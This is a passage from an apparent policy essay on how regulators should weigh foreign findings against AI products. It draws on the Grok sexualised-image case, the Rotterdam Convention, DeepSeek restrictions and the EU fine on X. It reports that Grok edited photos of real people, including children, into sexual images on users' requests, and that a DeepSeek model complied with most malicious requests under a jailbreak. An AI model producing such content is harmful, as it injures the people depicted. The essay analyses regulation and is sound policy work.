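An authority that has the evidence and the legal power to act still has to decide when to act and which measure to use. In January 2026, many authorities faced this decision about the same product. Users of the social network X could post a photo of a real person and have Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edit it to show the person undressed or in a sexual pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more.

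The dates below come from the authorities' announcements, from news reports and from Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

| Country | Date (2026) | First major measure | Legal basis | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Temporary block on Grok | Anti-pornography laws | Reopened on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Temporary block on Grok | Laws against obscene online content | Reopened 23 January; monitoring continues |
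| United Kingdom | 12 January | Investigation of X by Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Open; narrowed on 14 October |
| Philippines | 15 January | Block on Grok | Cybercrime rules, including on child sexual abuse | Agreed in January to reopen |
| California | 16 January | Cease-and-desist letter to xAI | Laws on child sexual abuse material, public decency and deepfake pornography | No known ruling |
| EU | 26 January | Investigation of X by the European Commission | Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December |
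| Ireland | 17 February | Data protection inquiry into X | Data Protection Act 2018 and EU privacy law | No known decision |

India moved even earlier, on 2 January, when its IT ministry told X to take the images down and report within 72 hours on what it was doing, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a Reuters summary. Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* (2026) adds that India threatened X's legal immunity. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok spreading the images, and on 3 February French investigators raided X's office in Paris.

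Some authorities that never blocked Grok started acting about as early as those that did. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain, RTTNews reports. Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January. It found the replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", according to Fortune (2026). After these similar exchanges, Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January and Ofcom opened an investigation the next day.

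The difference is partly legal, since Ofcom needs a court order to block a service. Experience also mattered, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had already restricted online services over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that this experience explains their speed better than religious conservatism does, since other religious countries did not act as forcefully.

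Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and Indonesia for 22. On 14 January xAI said it had restricted image editing and had stopped users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. By then both blocks were in place and Britain was investigating, and California demanded answers that same day, so it is impossible to say which of them led xAI to act.

Ofcom's slower inquiry found a problem that a block would have missed. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that had not passed an age check could sometimes open pornography that X had put behind an age gate. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its child-protection case, without making a finding, to finish the rest of the investigation faster.

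### Whether the authorities used each other's findings

Regulators mostly seem to have acted on their own grounds rather than on one another's findings. Indonesia cited its own pornography laws when it blocked Grok, and Malaysia cited the companies' answers to its own letters. Ofcom acted on "widespread reports". The Irish regulator had been questioning X since the first media coverage, according to Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*. Trajano warned that unless Southeast Asian countries coordinated, vulnerable people might stay unprotected wherever safeguards were weakest.

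The EU is a partial exception because its law divides enforcement among regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for the whole bloc on X's handling of personal data, so it framed its inquiry around people across the EU (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

In the first days, each country's authorities could easily gather their own evidence, because Grok posted the images in public, where any official with an account could see them. Foreign evidence would have been more useful later, when authorities had to judge whether xAI's changes worked. Ofcom's researchers were due to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. By then Malaysia had already restored access, while PBS reported that authorities in Europe weren't satisfied with the changes. Malaysia and the European authorities could both have been right, because xAI was blocking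 features country by country, but only a comparison of tests from several countries could have settled whether they were.

Legal differences also limited how far a finding in one country could apply in another. The California Attorney General's Office sent xAI a letter demanding an end to child sexual abuse material, which is a crime in California (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) notes that the letter also relied on a deepfake law only two weeks old. Australia's online safety regulator said that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the Australian definition of such material. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so a British finding against X would prove little about Grok's separate app.

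### A formal trigger: the Rotterdam Convention

Press coverage set off most of the action on Grok. Chemicals regulators have a more orderly method. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous pesticides and industrial chemicals, national bans can start an international review. Countries adopted the treaty in 1998, it took effect in 2004, and it has 167 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

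Under the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014), a country that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. The secretariat has up to six months to check that the notice is complete, and then sends a summary to every party. A single notice leads only to this warning, but when a complete notice about the same chemical arrives from a country in another region, both go to a committee of government-appointed experts.

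The committee checks that each ban followed a risk evaluation that used data from recognised scientific methods and reviewed conditions in the country that imposed the ban. It also considers whether the reasons for the ban apply only in a limited area. If both notices pass, it recommends that the conference of all the parties list the chemical.

Once a chemical is listed, each country has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions, so listing is not itself a ban. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with each decision. A country that refuses imports must refuse them from every source and stop making the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a local producer.

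Many developing countries cannot produce a full risk evaluation of a chemical. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *The Rotterdam Convention and the Chemical Review Committee* describes how such a country can use bridging information, which means relying on an evaluation from another country with similar conditions. The evaluation must still cover the chemical's effects under local conditions of use.

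The second notice is hard to get. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Chemicals awaiting a matching notification of final regulatory action* refers to more than 200 complete notices for chemicals that are not yet listed. Agreement at the conference is harder still, because listing requires consensus. In 2025 the parties listed two substances and failed to agree on several others. The parties have long accepted that chrysotile asbestos meets all the criteria, yet it remains unlisted. At the same round of meetings, countries agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with exemptions, under a sister treaty. Days later, according to IISD, they could not agree to share information about it when it is traded.

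An AI version could copy the first half of this procedure. Two findings from different regions, each backed by a risk evaluation, would start a joint review without a vote. It should not copy the consensus requirement or the pace, since the 90 days, six months and nine months add up to a year and a half, not counting the wait for a second notice. It would also have to drop the convention's warning that intentional misuse is not in itself an adequate reason to list a chemical. That warning makes sense when somebody uses a pesticide as a poison, but every sexualised image from Grok began with a user's deliberate request, so a similar clause could have kept Grok out of the review.

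### When restricting is better than waiting

The convention decides when a review starts, but B's authority also needs to know how sure it must be before it restricts the pharmacy app. It can compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real in B. If B restricts a safe app, the needless restriction costs *C*. If B waits and the danger is real, the delay costs *L*. The expected cost of restricting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of waiting is *pL*, so B should restrict when

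*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Both costs should cover the same period, such as the three months B needs for its own investigation. *L* is the harm the restriction would have prevented, minus what users would have lost because of it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*. If *L* is nine times *C*, B should restrict once the probability passes 10%, accepting up to nine needless restrictions for each real danger it stops. If *L* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%.

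The same danger can have a low threshold for one measure and a high threshold for another. Suppose that waiting three months would cost €900,000 in hospital treatment and lost health if the app is dangerous. If the app is safe, blocking only its answers about doses would cost €100,000, because customers would have to phone a pharmacist, and closing the whole app would cost €900,000. The threshold is then 10% for the block and 50% for the closure. But the block would already prevent most of the harm, so B should count in *L* only the harm that would remain after it, which makes the threshold for closure much higher than 50%.

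*C* and *L* also fall on different people. A needless block hurts the company and its customers, while waiting hurts patients, so setting the ratio is partly a political judgment. B should set it for each kind of harm before a case arises, so that lobbying by the company or news coverage of patients doesn't sway the decision.

### What one finding is worth, and what a second adds

To estimate *p*, B can start with how common dangerous products of this kind are, then adjust for each finding. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 such products are dangerous, a starting probability (or prior) of 10%, and that A's authority flags 80% of dangerous products and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It will flag 80 dangerous products and 90 safe ones, so a product it flags has an 80 in 170, or 47%, chance of being dangerous.

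| What B knows | Dangerous products that fit | Safe products that fit | Probability of danger | Restrict if *L* = 9*C* (10%)? | Restrict if *L* = *C* (50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 100 | 900 | 10% | Borderline | No |
| One finding | 80 | 90 | 47% | Yes | No |
| A second, independent finding | 64 | 9 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| A second finding that copies the first | 80 | 90 | 47% | Yes | No |
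| A second authority investigates and clears the product | 16 | 81 | 16% | Yes | No |
| One finding from an authority that flags 60% of safe products | 80 | 540 | 13% | Yes | No |

The second authority in the table is as accurate as A's. If it does its own investigation, it flags 64 of the 80 dangerous products and only 9 of the 90 safe ones. If it simply repeats A's conclusion, it flags all 170, and B learns nothing new. Cases in between are common. If the second authority copies half the time and investigates properly the other half, its flag raises the probability that a product is dangerous to 59%.

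B therefore has to find out where a second finding came from. Two authorities' findings count separately if each examined different patients and ran its own tests, but they amount to little more than one finding if both relied on the same evaluator's report. The Rotterdam Convention requires notices from two regions, which is only a rough safeguard because an authority can copy from another continent as easily as from a neighbour. Its requirement for a risk evaluation based on local conditions is a stronger safeguard. Many authorities reacted to Grok after the same news coverage, as others had grounded the 737 MAX on the same few reports, although with Grok officials could at least check the images themselves.

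An authority that flags most of what it examines provides weak evidence, even if it rarely misses a danger. Its finding raises the probability that a product is dangerous only from 10% to 13%. That still justifies a measure when *L* is nine times *C*, but only because the probability was already at the threshold. If 1% of such products are dangerous, even a finding from the careful authority raises the probability only to 7%, and B should wait for a second independent finding, which would raise it to 39%.

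A local test can settle the matter faster than a second foreign investigation. Suppose that B, after one careful foreign finding, runs trials that would expose 95% of dangerous products and never condemn a safe one. If the app passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 4%, because only 4 of the 80 dangerous products would pass, along with all 90 safe ones. B can then leave the app alone under either threshold.

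These figures are illustrative. No AI authority has a record long enough to show its error rates, so B will have to guess A's from cruder signs, such as how many of A's past orders courts have overturned. The rule also works poorly for extreme harms. If someone alleges that a model could cause a catastrophe, *L* may be a thousand times *C*, and B would have to restrict the model at a probability of 0.1%, a threshold that almost any rumour could meet. For such claims, B should ask for a specific account of how the harm would happen, and start with urgent questions and tests.

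### Matching the trigger to the response

Because *C* rises with each step up the range of responses, so should the evidence.

| Response | What should be enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the company | One credible report from any source, if the product or its model is in use at home | A false alarm costs a few days of letter-writing |
| Local testing | One finding, or one well-documented case, about the same model | Testing costs the authority little and the company less |
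| Interim measure | A harmful result in local tests, or one finding with its evidence disclosed and a similar deployment configuration | The measure is temporary, and it can be narrow |
| Fine | Proof of a breach of the country's own law | A fine protects nobody while B investigates, so B loses little by waiting |
| Ban | Danger confirmed at home, a hearing for the company, and no narrower measure that works | The cost of a mistake is high and continues until somebody corrects it |

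Two independent findings from abroad make a ban easier to justify, but they should not replace confirmation at home, because both could be correct about the chatbot in A without applying to the pharmacy app.

Some harms justify an interim measure based on a single foreign finding, before B has run any tests. These include death, serious injury, and sexual material about real people, because victims cannot get the images back once others have copied them. They also include break-ins by an AI agent, which may reach computers in several countries before any of them finishes an investigation. The Rotterdam Convention makes a similar exception for pesticide formulations that cause severe effects soon after exposure. A single developing country can propose one for listing without a matching notice from another region, though the proposal only starts a review.

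B can wait longer when a harm develops slowly, because delay does less damage. If A's finding concerns emotional dependence that builds up over a year, B can spend three months examining its own long-term users before it acts, unless people have already died. If A acted on a rule against misleading advertising, B should usually only ask questions until it knows whether anybody was hurt.

In the invented case, this means B writes to the developer and the pharmacy chain on the day it learns of A's order. It also blocks dosing answers at once, leaving the app's other functions alone, because internal bleeding can kill and the block imposes little burden. It tests the app the same week and lifts the block if the app passes.

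In the Grok case, there was little doubt about the danger because the images were public. Choosing the measure was harder. Blocking the whole chatbot also took away its ordinary uses, while switching off image editing would have removed most of the harm with much less disruption. An authority that can order only a full block faces a higher *C* than one that can order a company to disable a single feature, so legislators who want quick action on AI should provide the power to order the narrower measure.

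### Expiry dates and lifting a restriction

An interim measure needs an expiry date, because the case for acting on partial evidence weakens as B gets time to collect more. If B wants to extend the measure, it should publish what it has learned since and apply the threshold again with the updated probability. The Rotterdam Convention similarly limits a default ban to one year. If a country doesn't say whether it accepts a listed chemical, exporters generally may not ship it there during that year.

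The three Southeast Asian governments restored access to Grok on the basis of different evidence. Malaysia's regulator did so "following confirmation that additional preventive and safety measures have been implemented", according to ContentAsia. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026) records that monitoring would continue. Indonesia relied on a written statement of X's plans, which an official described to ANTARA as a basis for evaluation. Access resumed there on 1 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026). The Philippines accepted a pledge to remove the image tools.

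A plan or a pledge is weaker evidence than a working change. It can be enough to lift a block if the authority can block again the next day and somebody is checking that the company follows through. But if a written promise alone can end a block, the company has little reason to finish the change.

B can avoid much of the argument over when to lift the block by setting the conditions in the original order. The order would specify which trials the app has to pass, in which languages, and with how many clean answers. If B wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of dosing answers are harmful, the chain needs 299 clean trials, and B should lift the block once the chain has them, even if the order does not expire for months. The chain would also have to report any later change to the model or instructions, so that B could repeat the trials.

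B must also keep track of any changes to A's finding. If a court in A overturns the order because the investigators misread the evidence, B's probability estimate should return to near where it started, and B should lift any measure that rested on the order alone. A should therefore tell everyone who received the finding about appeals and corrections. Under the Rotterdam Convention, any party can submit new information to get a chemical removed from the list, but removal takes the same consensus as listing, so one objector can keep an outdated entry in force. A restriction that expires unless renewed avoids this problem.

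### Automatic triggers or discretion

The clearest argument for an automatic trigger is speed. Eleven months after Grok's images appeared, the European Commission had still not decided its case. If an agreement had made Indonesia's decision of 10 January automatically switch off image editing in every member country, users in all of them would have been protected within days, including in countries whose authorities have no one to test a model.

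Automatic triggers also make it easier to treat companies equally, because a rule fixed in advance sets the same consequence for a developer from a friendly country as for one from a rival. Officials under pressure can point to the rule, whereas a regulator with full discretion is easier to sway. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement against platforms.

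But an automatic trigger spreads mistakes as quickly as protection. In the worked example, even the careful authority's 170 findings included 90 about safe products. If ten countries adopted all of them automatically, they would impose 900 needless restrictions along with 800 justified ones. Differences in local conditions would add to the errors. Authorities might also become reluctant to publish a finding that would close ten markets, and the company would have much more reason to fight it in court.

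The less burdensome steps should be automatic, and the receiving authority should use its judgment on the rest. When a foreign finding concerns a model in domestic use, the authority should have to question the company and, where it can, test the product within a fixed number of days. For a short list of grave harms, a narrow interim measure could apply by default unless the authority opts out, as EASA can with a foreign airworthiness directive. The authority would still decide on fines and bans itself. It should have to publish its reasons if it opts out or takes no action, so that residents can find out whether it considered the warning.

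## Telling safety action from political action

An authority that acts quickly on foreign findings is easier to exploit. If B restricts products within days of an order from A, A's government can damage a foreign company's business in B just by issuing an order.

Politicised enforcement means using safety powers, or refusing to use them, for reasons other than safety. One form is restricting a rival country's product on a safety pretext, which causes false alarms. A would be doing this if it ordered the chatbot off the market to help one of its own companies. The other form is shielding a domestic company from a justified finding, which leaves people exposed to real dangers. C would be doing this if it threatened A with tariffs until A withdrew its order.

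A political motive does not make a finding wrong. A's ministers may want C's developer to fail and still be right that its chatbot tells patients to double a dose. Motives are often mixed, and officials rarely admit to the political ones. B will usually learn more by examining the measure itself, including the evidence for it and the products it does not cover, than by guessing what A's ministers wanted.

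### The restrictions on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched Western competitors at a fraction of the cost, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. People could use it through DeepSeek's app and website, which run on servers in China, or download the weights and run it on their own computers. Governments began restricting it within days.

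| Date | Authority | Measure | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection |
| 31 January 2025 | NASA | Barred staff from using DeepSeek with agency data or devices | Security of government devices |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Banned DeepSeek from federal government devices | Security of government devices |
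| February 2025 | South Korea | Restricted it on government computers, then halted new downloads of the app | Device security, then data protection |
| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | Banned it on state devices and networks | Device security and rivalry with China |
| 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Transfers of personal data to China |
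| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them | Data access by China, device security |

Texas and New York also restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Most of these measures cover only a government's own computers. The 2026 US order, for example, leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A government can choose its own software much as any employer can, and it can reasonably do so on less evidence than it would need to restrict the public. B's authority would be wrong to treat the decisions by NASA, Australia and Virginia as three findings that DeepSeek is dangerous,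 because they are employers' policies rather than investigations.

### Which grounds had findings behind them

South Korea's data protection commission published the most useful findings, on 24 April 2025. It found that DeepSeek's app had sent users' prompts and information about their devices and networks to Beijing Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, without proper consent (The Express Tribune, 2025). Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) adds that users could not opt out of having their prompts used for training. DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers, said they served to improve security and the user experience, and stopped sending prompts on 10 April.

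The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the company had by then added age checks and fixed several security flaws. The app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the commission halted downloads.

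Italy had less evidence when it acted. Its authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer insufficient and imposed the restriction. Hostility to China is a poor explanation for its decision, because in March 2023 the same authority had temporarily restricted ChatGPT, an American product, also on data protection grounds.

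The measures on government devices had less published support. Australia announced that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable risk but did not publish the underlying assessment. Virginia's order cited studies that found unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Unencrypted transmission is a good reason to keep an app off an official's phone. The other two findings are about content, and a harmful answer to an official does not by itself endanger the state's network.

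Virginia's governor made rivalry with China explicit when he spoke of safeguarding the state's information "from the Chinese Communist Party" (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). That phrase can describe a real espionage risk as well as a political position.

Content has mostly been a supporting argument for enforcement. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so foreign authorities have reason to be wary of the comparison, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the test.

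### The 2026 US order

The DHS order followed a recommendation from a council created by a 2018 supply-chain security law. According to the Federal Register, the council includes DHS, the intelligence services and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce, so its members have both security and commercial responsibilities.

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the order's grounds are that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' systems, and that prompts from American officials could reach those authorities. It also cites a security firm's analysis that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

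These are good reasons not to use the app on a government phone, but the order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models. If an American contractor runs the downloaded weights on a server in Ohio, with no connection to DeepSeek, the prompts do not go to China and nobody uses the iPhone app. For such a product, the order's reason is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". DHS could have tested that possibility because the weights are public.

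The order was dated 24 July but was not published in the Federal Register until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days after it was issued to request an exception, and if that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September. During that time, companies selling products built on DeepSeek could not have checked the government's reasons unless an agency had shared them.

Global Times, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, reported in *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and national security a pretext. Chinese officials would probably have objected however good the evidence was, so we can learn little about the order from their reaction. The US handling of its trade blacklist is more informative. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report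 that the White House held off updating the list to avoid tension with Beijing before President Trump's state visit to China. Listing DeepSeek would restrict what American companies may sell to it, not who may use its models. Still, the planned visit did not make DeepSeek any less of a security risk.

In September 2026 American agencies also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training their models on answers extracted from American models, a practice called distillation. The accusation concerns harm to American developers, not to users. The DHS order does not cite it, although both complaints against DeepSeek were made within the same few months.

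### The American reaction to the fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about whether X had verified an account, that its advertising database did not meet the rules, and that it had obstructed researchers seeking public data.

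The US government treated the fine as an attack on the country, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said so the same day. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral among them. A week later the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

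The dispute widened in 2026. On 21 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that lawmakers had requested a Section 301 investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Three days later, Trump threatened new tariffs after the Commission penalised Google under the Digital Markets Act (Campbell, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, 2026). He also said the United States would investigate EU trade practices, and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Section 301, a provision of US trade law, lets the US Trade Representative decide whether a foreign practice is unfair and then impose tariffs, so the same government makes the complaint and rules on it.

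X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X there. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that the case would not affect relations with Washington, where talks over tariffs were continuing (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Whether the EU was targeting American companies

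The Justice Department said the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That is hard to accept in X's case, because X has millions of European users and a subsidiary in Dublin. The department has a better argument that the fine disregards the legal separation between a company and its owner, since, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*, it objects that the fine also targets Elon Musk personally and other companies he owns. The General Court can rule on that objection without deciding whether the checkmarks were deceptive.

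American officials also call the DSA censorship. The three breaches behind this fine concern labels, advertising records and access to data, and X can correct all of them without deleting a post. The objection is stronger against the DSA as a whole, which requires large platforms to reduce risks from what users post. On Grok's sexualised images, however, California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter ten days before the Commission opened its own investigation.

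The third complaint is that the rules single out American firms. The Commission replied that its case did not target any nationality, and its spokesperson said it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". The DSA's strictest duties apply to any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of these platforms are American, but they also include the Chinese-owned TikTok, Temu and AliExpress and the German retailer Zalando.

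On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising database without a fine, after TikTok made binding commitments to change it. An American critic could say that the Commission treated the Chinese-owned platform more leniently. The Commission's answer is that companies that comply avoid fines. Comparing what each company offered to change, and when, would help show whether the Commission favored TikTok.

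The court has yet to decide whether the fine was justified, so it is too early to say whether the United States is shielding a company from a justified finding. The United States has joined the court case, where judges can check its arguments against the evidence. It has also used tariffs and visa bans, which put the same pressure on the Commission whether its finding is right or wrong. Cook and Chan report that joining the case was the Justice Department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Mississippi. No European regulator was involved in the Mississippi lawsuit, so opposition to foreign rules cannot fully explain the department's interest.

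A tariff threat would also distort the calculation that B's authority makes before it restricts the pharmacy app. In that calculation, *C* is the loss that a needless restriction would cause the company and its customers. If country C's government threatens tariffs on B's car exports, officials may be tempted to add the carmakers' losses to *C*, which would strengthen the case for leaving the app alone although the app itself hasn't changed. The authority should leave such threats out of the calculation. If B's ministers decide that the exports matter more, they should overrule the authority publicly and take responsibility for the decision. The temptation will be stronger in a small country than in the EU, which can threaten tariffs of its own.

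### How trade law tests for a hidden motive

Governments have long used food safety rules to keep out foreign products. The World Trade Organization (WTO) SPS Agreement, in force since 1995, covers measures that protect human, animal and plant health. It lets judges test such a measure without proof of what any minister intended.

Under the agreement, a country must base its measure on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. It must not set arbitrarily different levels of protection against comparable risks if the difference leads to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. When the evidence is insufficient, a country can adopt a provisional measure based on the available information, including measures other countries have taken. It must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. B could defend its interim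 block on dosing advice in much the same way, since it would be acting on A's finding while running its own tests.

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body applied these rules to Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, in place since 1975. Australia argued that the salmon could introduce fish diseases. The Appellate Body found that Australia's risk assessment identified the diseases but did not properly evaluate how likely they were to arrive. Australia also allowed imports of live ornamental fish and frozen bait herring, which posed at least as great a risk.

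Other evidence supported the judges' conclusion that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. A draft Australian report in 1995 recommended allowing the salmon in under certain conditions, but the final version in 1996 recommended keeping the ban and did not adequately explain the change. Australia also had no similarly strict controls on the movement of salmon within the country. For an AI product, the equivalent of the bait herring would be a domestic model that has the same fault and stays on the market.

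### Which trade rules could cover AI

The SPS Agreement does not apply to chatbots. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers product rules for goods, so it could apply to a robot or a medical device that contains a model. An online chatbot is more likely to come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

GATS generally forbids a country to treat one member's services worse than another's. It also forbids favouring domestic services, but only in the sectors a country has agreed to open. Most countries wrote their lists of the sectors they would open in the 1990s, when "computer services" did not include anything like a chatbot, so they could disagree about whether those lists cover AI. A country may still restrict a service to protect health, safety, privacy or public order, as long as the restriction is not a disguised barrier to trade or a means of arbitrary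 discrimination.

In 2005 the Appellate Body applied these rules to an online service when Antigua challenged a United States ban on remote gambling. It accepted that the ban served to protect public morals, but held that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

Two exceptions would remove many AI disputes from these rules. The main GATS duties do not apply to services that governments buy for their own use, so China would have little basis for challenging most of the DeepSeek bans on official devices. It would have a better case against a restriction on public use, such as Italy's. GATS also allows measures that a country considers necessary for its essential security. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can review whether a country properly invoked the equivalent exception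 for goods, but the United States maintains that they cannot.

Even a country with a good case may not get a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The losing side can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless both countries have joined an alternative arrangement. B's authority can still use the same method on a foreign finding without a WTO ruling.

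### Five checks and how governments evade them

B can apply five checks to A's finding. South Korea's action, the DHS order and the fine on X show how the results can differ.

| Check | South Korea on the DeepSeek app | DHS order on DeepSeek | EU fine on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Yes | For the app's flaws, but not for malware in the models | The Commission explained the three breaches |
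| Equal treatment of domestic products | The same authority fined Korea's own Kakao in 2024 | Its main ground, servers in China, does not affect American products | One user threshold for every platform, though most above it are American |
| A finding others can repeat | Yes, by recording what the app sends | Yes for the app's flaws | Largely, by inspecting the checkmarks and the advertising database |
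| Time limit | Downloads resumed after about ten weeks | No expiry date | Does not apply to a fine |
| Appeal | Korean courts | A federal appeals court | General Court, case pending |

A government can meet the demand for published evidence with evidence that supports only part of its measure. DHS did this when it cited flaws in an iPhone app to support an order that also covers products without the app. A government can also withhold its reasons. In September 2025 the US intelligence director's office published the first order under the same 2018 law, against the Swiss software company Acronis, and gave no reason for it, according to LexBlog. Secrecy is sometimes necessary to protect a source, but B cannot give weight to evidence it has not seen. B should go through A's measure part by part and rely only on the parts that the evidence supports.

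A government can evade the check on equal treatment by choosing a criterion that only foreign products meet. Server location, for example, looks neutral and can reflect a real risk. B should ask what the criterion is meant to prevent. If the concern is that a foreign government could read officials' prompts, A should also have considered chatbots hosted in other foreign countries, including friendly ones.

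Action against a domestic company does not prove a safety motive either, because a government can use a security power to win a dispute with any company, foreign or domestic. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes how the US government labelled Anthropic, an American developer, a supply chain risk in 2026. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. When the article appeared, the government had not published any order against the company under the 2018 law.

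A repeatable finding can mislead if A selected the questions. A's testers could try a thousand prompts and publish only the fifty on which the foreign model did worst. Anyone who reran those fifty would confirm the result, although one of A's own models might have failed just as often on a different fifty. B should write its own prompts and test one or two of A's models too. If A's models fail at the same rate, B has found a danger that A overlooked at home, and should act on that too.

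A government can easily evade a time limit by renewing the measure whenever it expires. The 2018 US law requires officials to review each order at least once a year, but the reviewers belong to the same government that issued it. A restriction may also start for good reasons and continue for other reasons, as China's long grounding of the 737 MAX may have done. B should look for new evidence at each renewal. If the third renewal repeats the first one's reasons even though the company has since changed its product, the original finding no longer supports the measure well.

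An appeal gives a company little protection if judges defer to the government whenever it mentions national security, or if the company cannot see the evidence against it. Under the 2018 law, a company has 30 days to answer a recommendation against it and can later petition a federal appeals court in Washington, but the government may withhold classified information from it. A slow appeal may also be little help to a small company, which could go bankrupt before it wins. B should therefore find out whether courts in A have ever overturned an order of this kind, and how long they took.

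Failing one check does not show that a finding is political. An inexperienced authority might forget to set an expiry date, and an honest one might have secret evidence. But a finding that fails several checks should barely change B's estimate of the danger, just as a finding from an authority that flags most of what it examines should barely change it. B can still question the company and run its own tests, which take few resources and give results that do not depend on A's motives. Even rivals have a reason to keep listening to each other. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the United States has proposed a system for notifying China about AI incidents that affect national security.

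The same checks apply to reassurances. If C's ministers complain about A's order and C's regulator announces a week later that the developer's chatbot is safe, B should ask which version the regulator tested, what questions it used, and whether A's investigators can repeat the results. If C's regulator has published nothing about its testing, B should not count the announcement as an independent investigation that cleared the product.

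## Keeping companies from exploiting the weakest regulator

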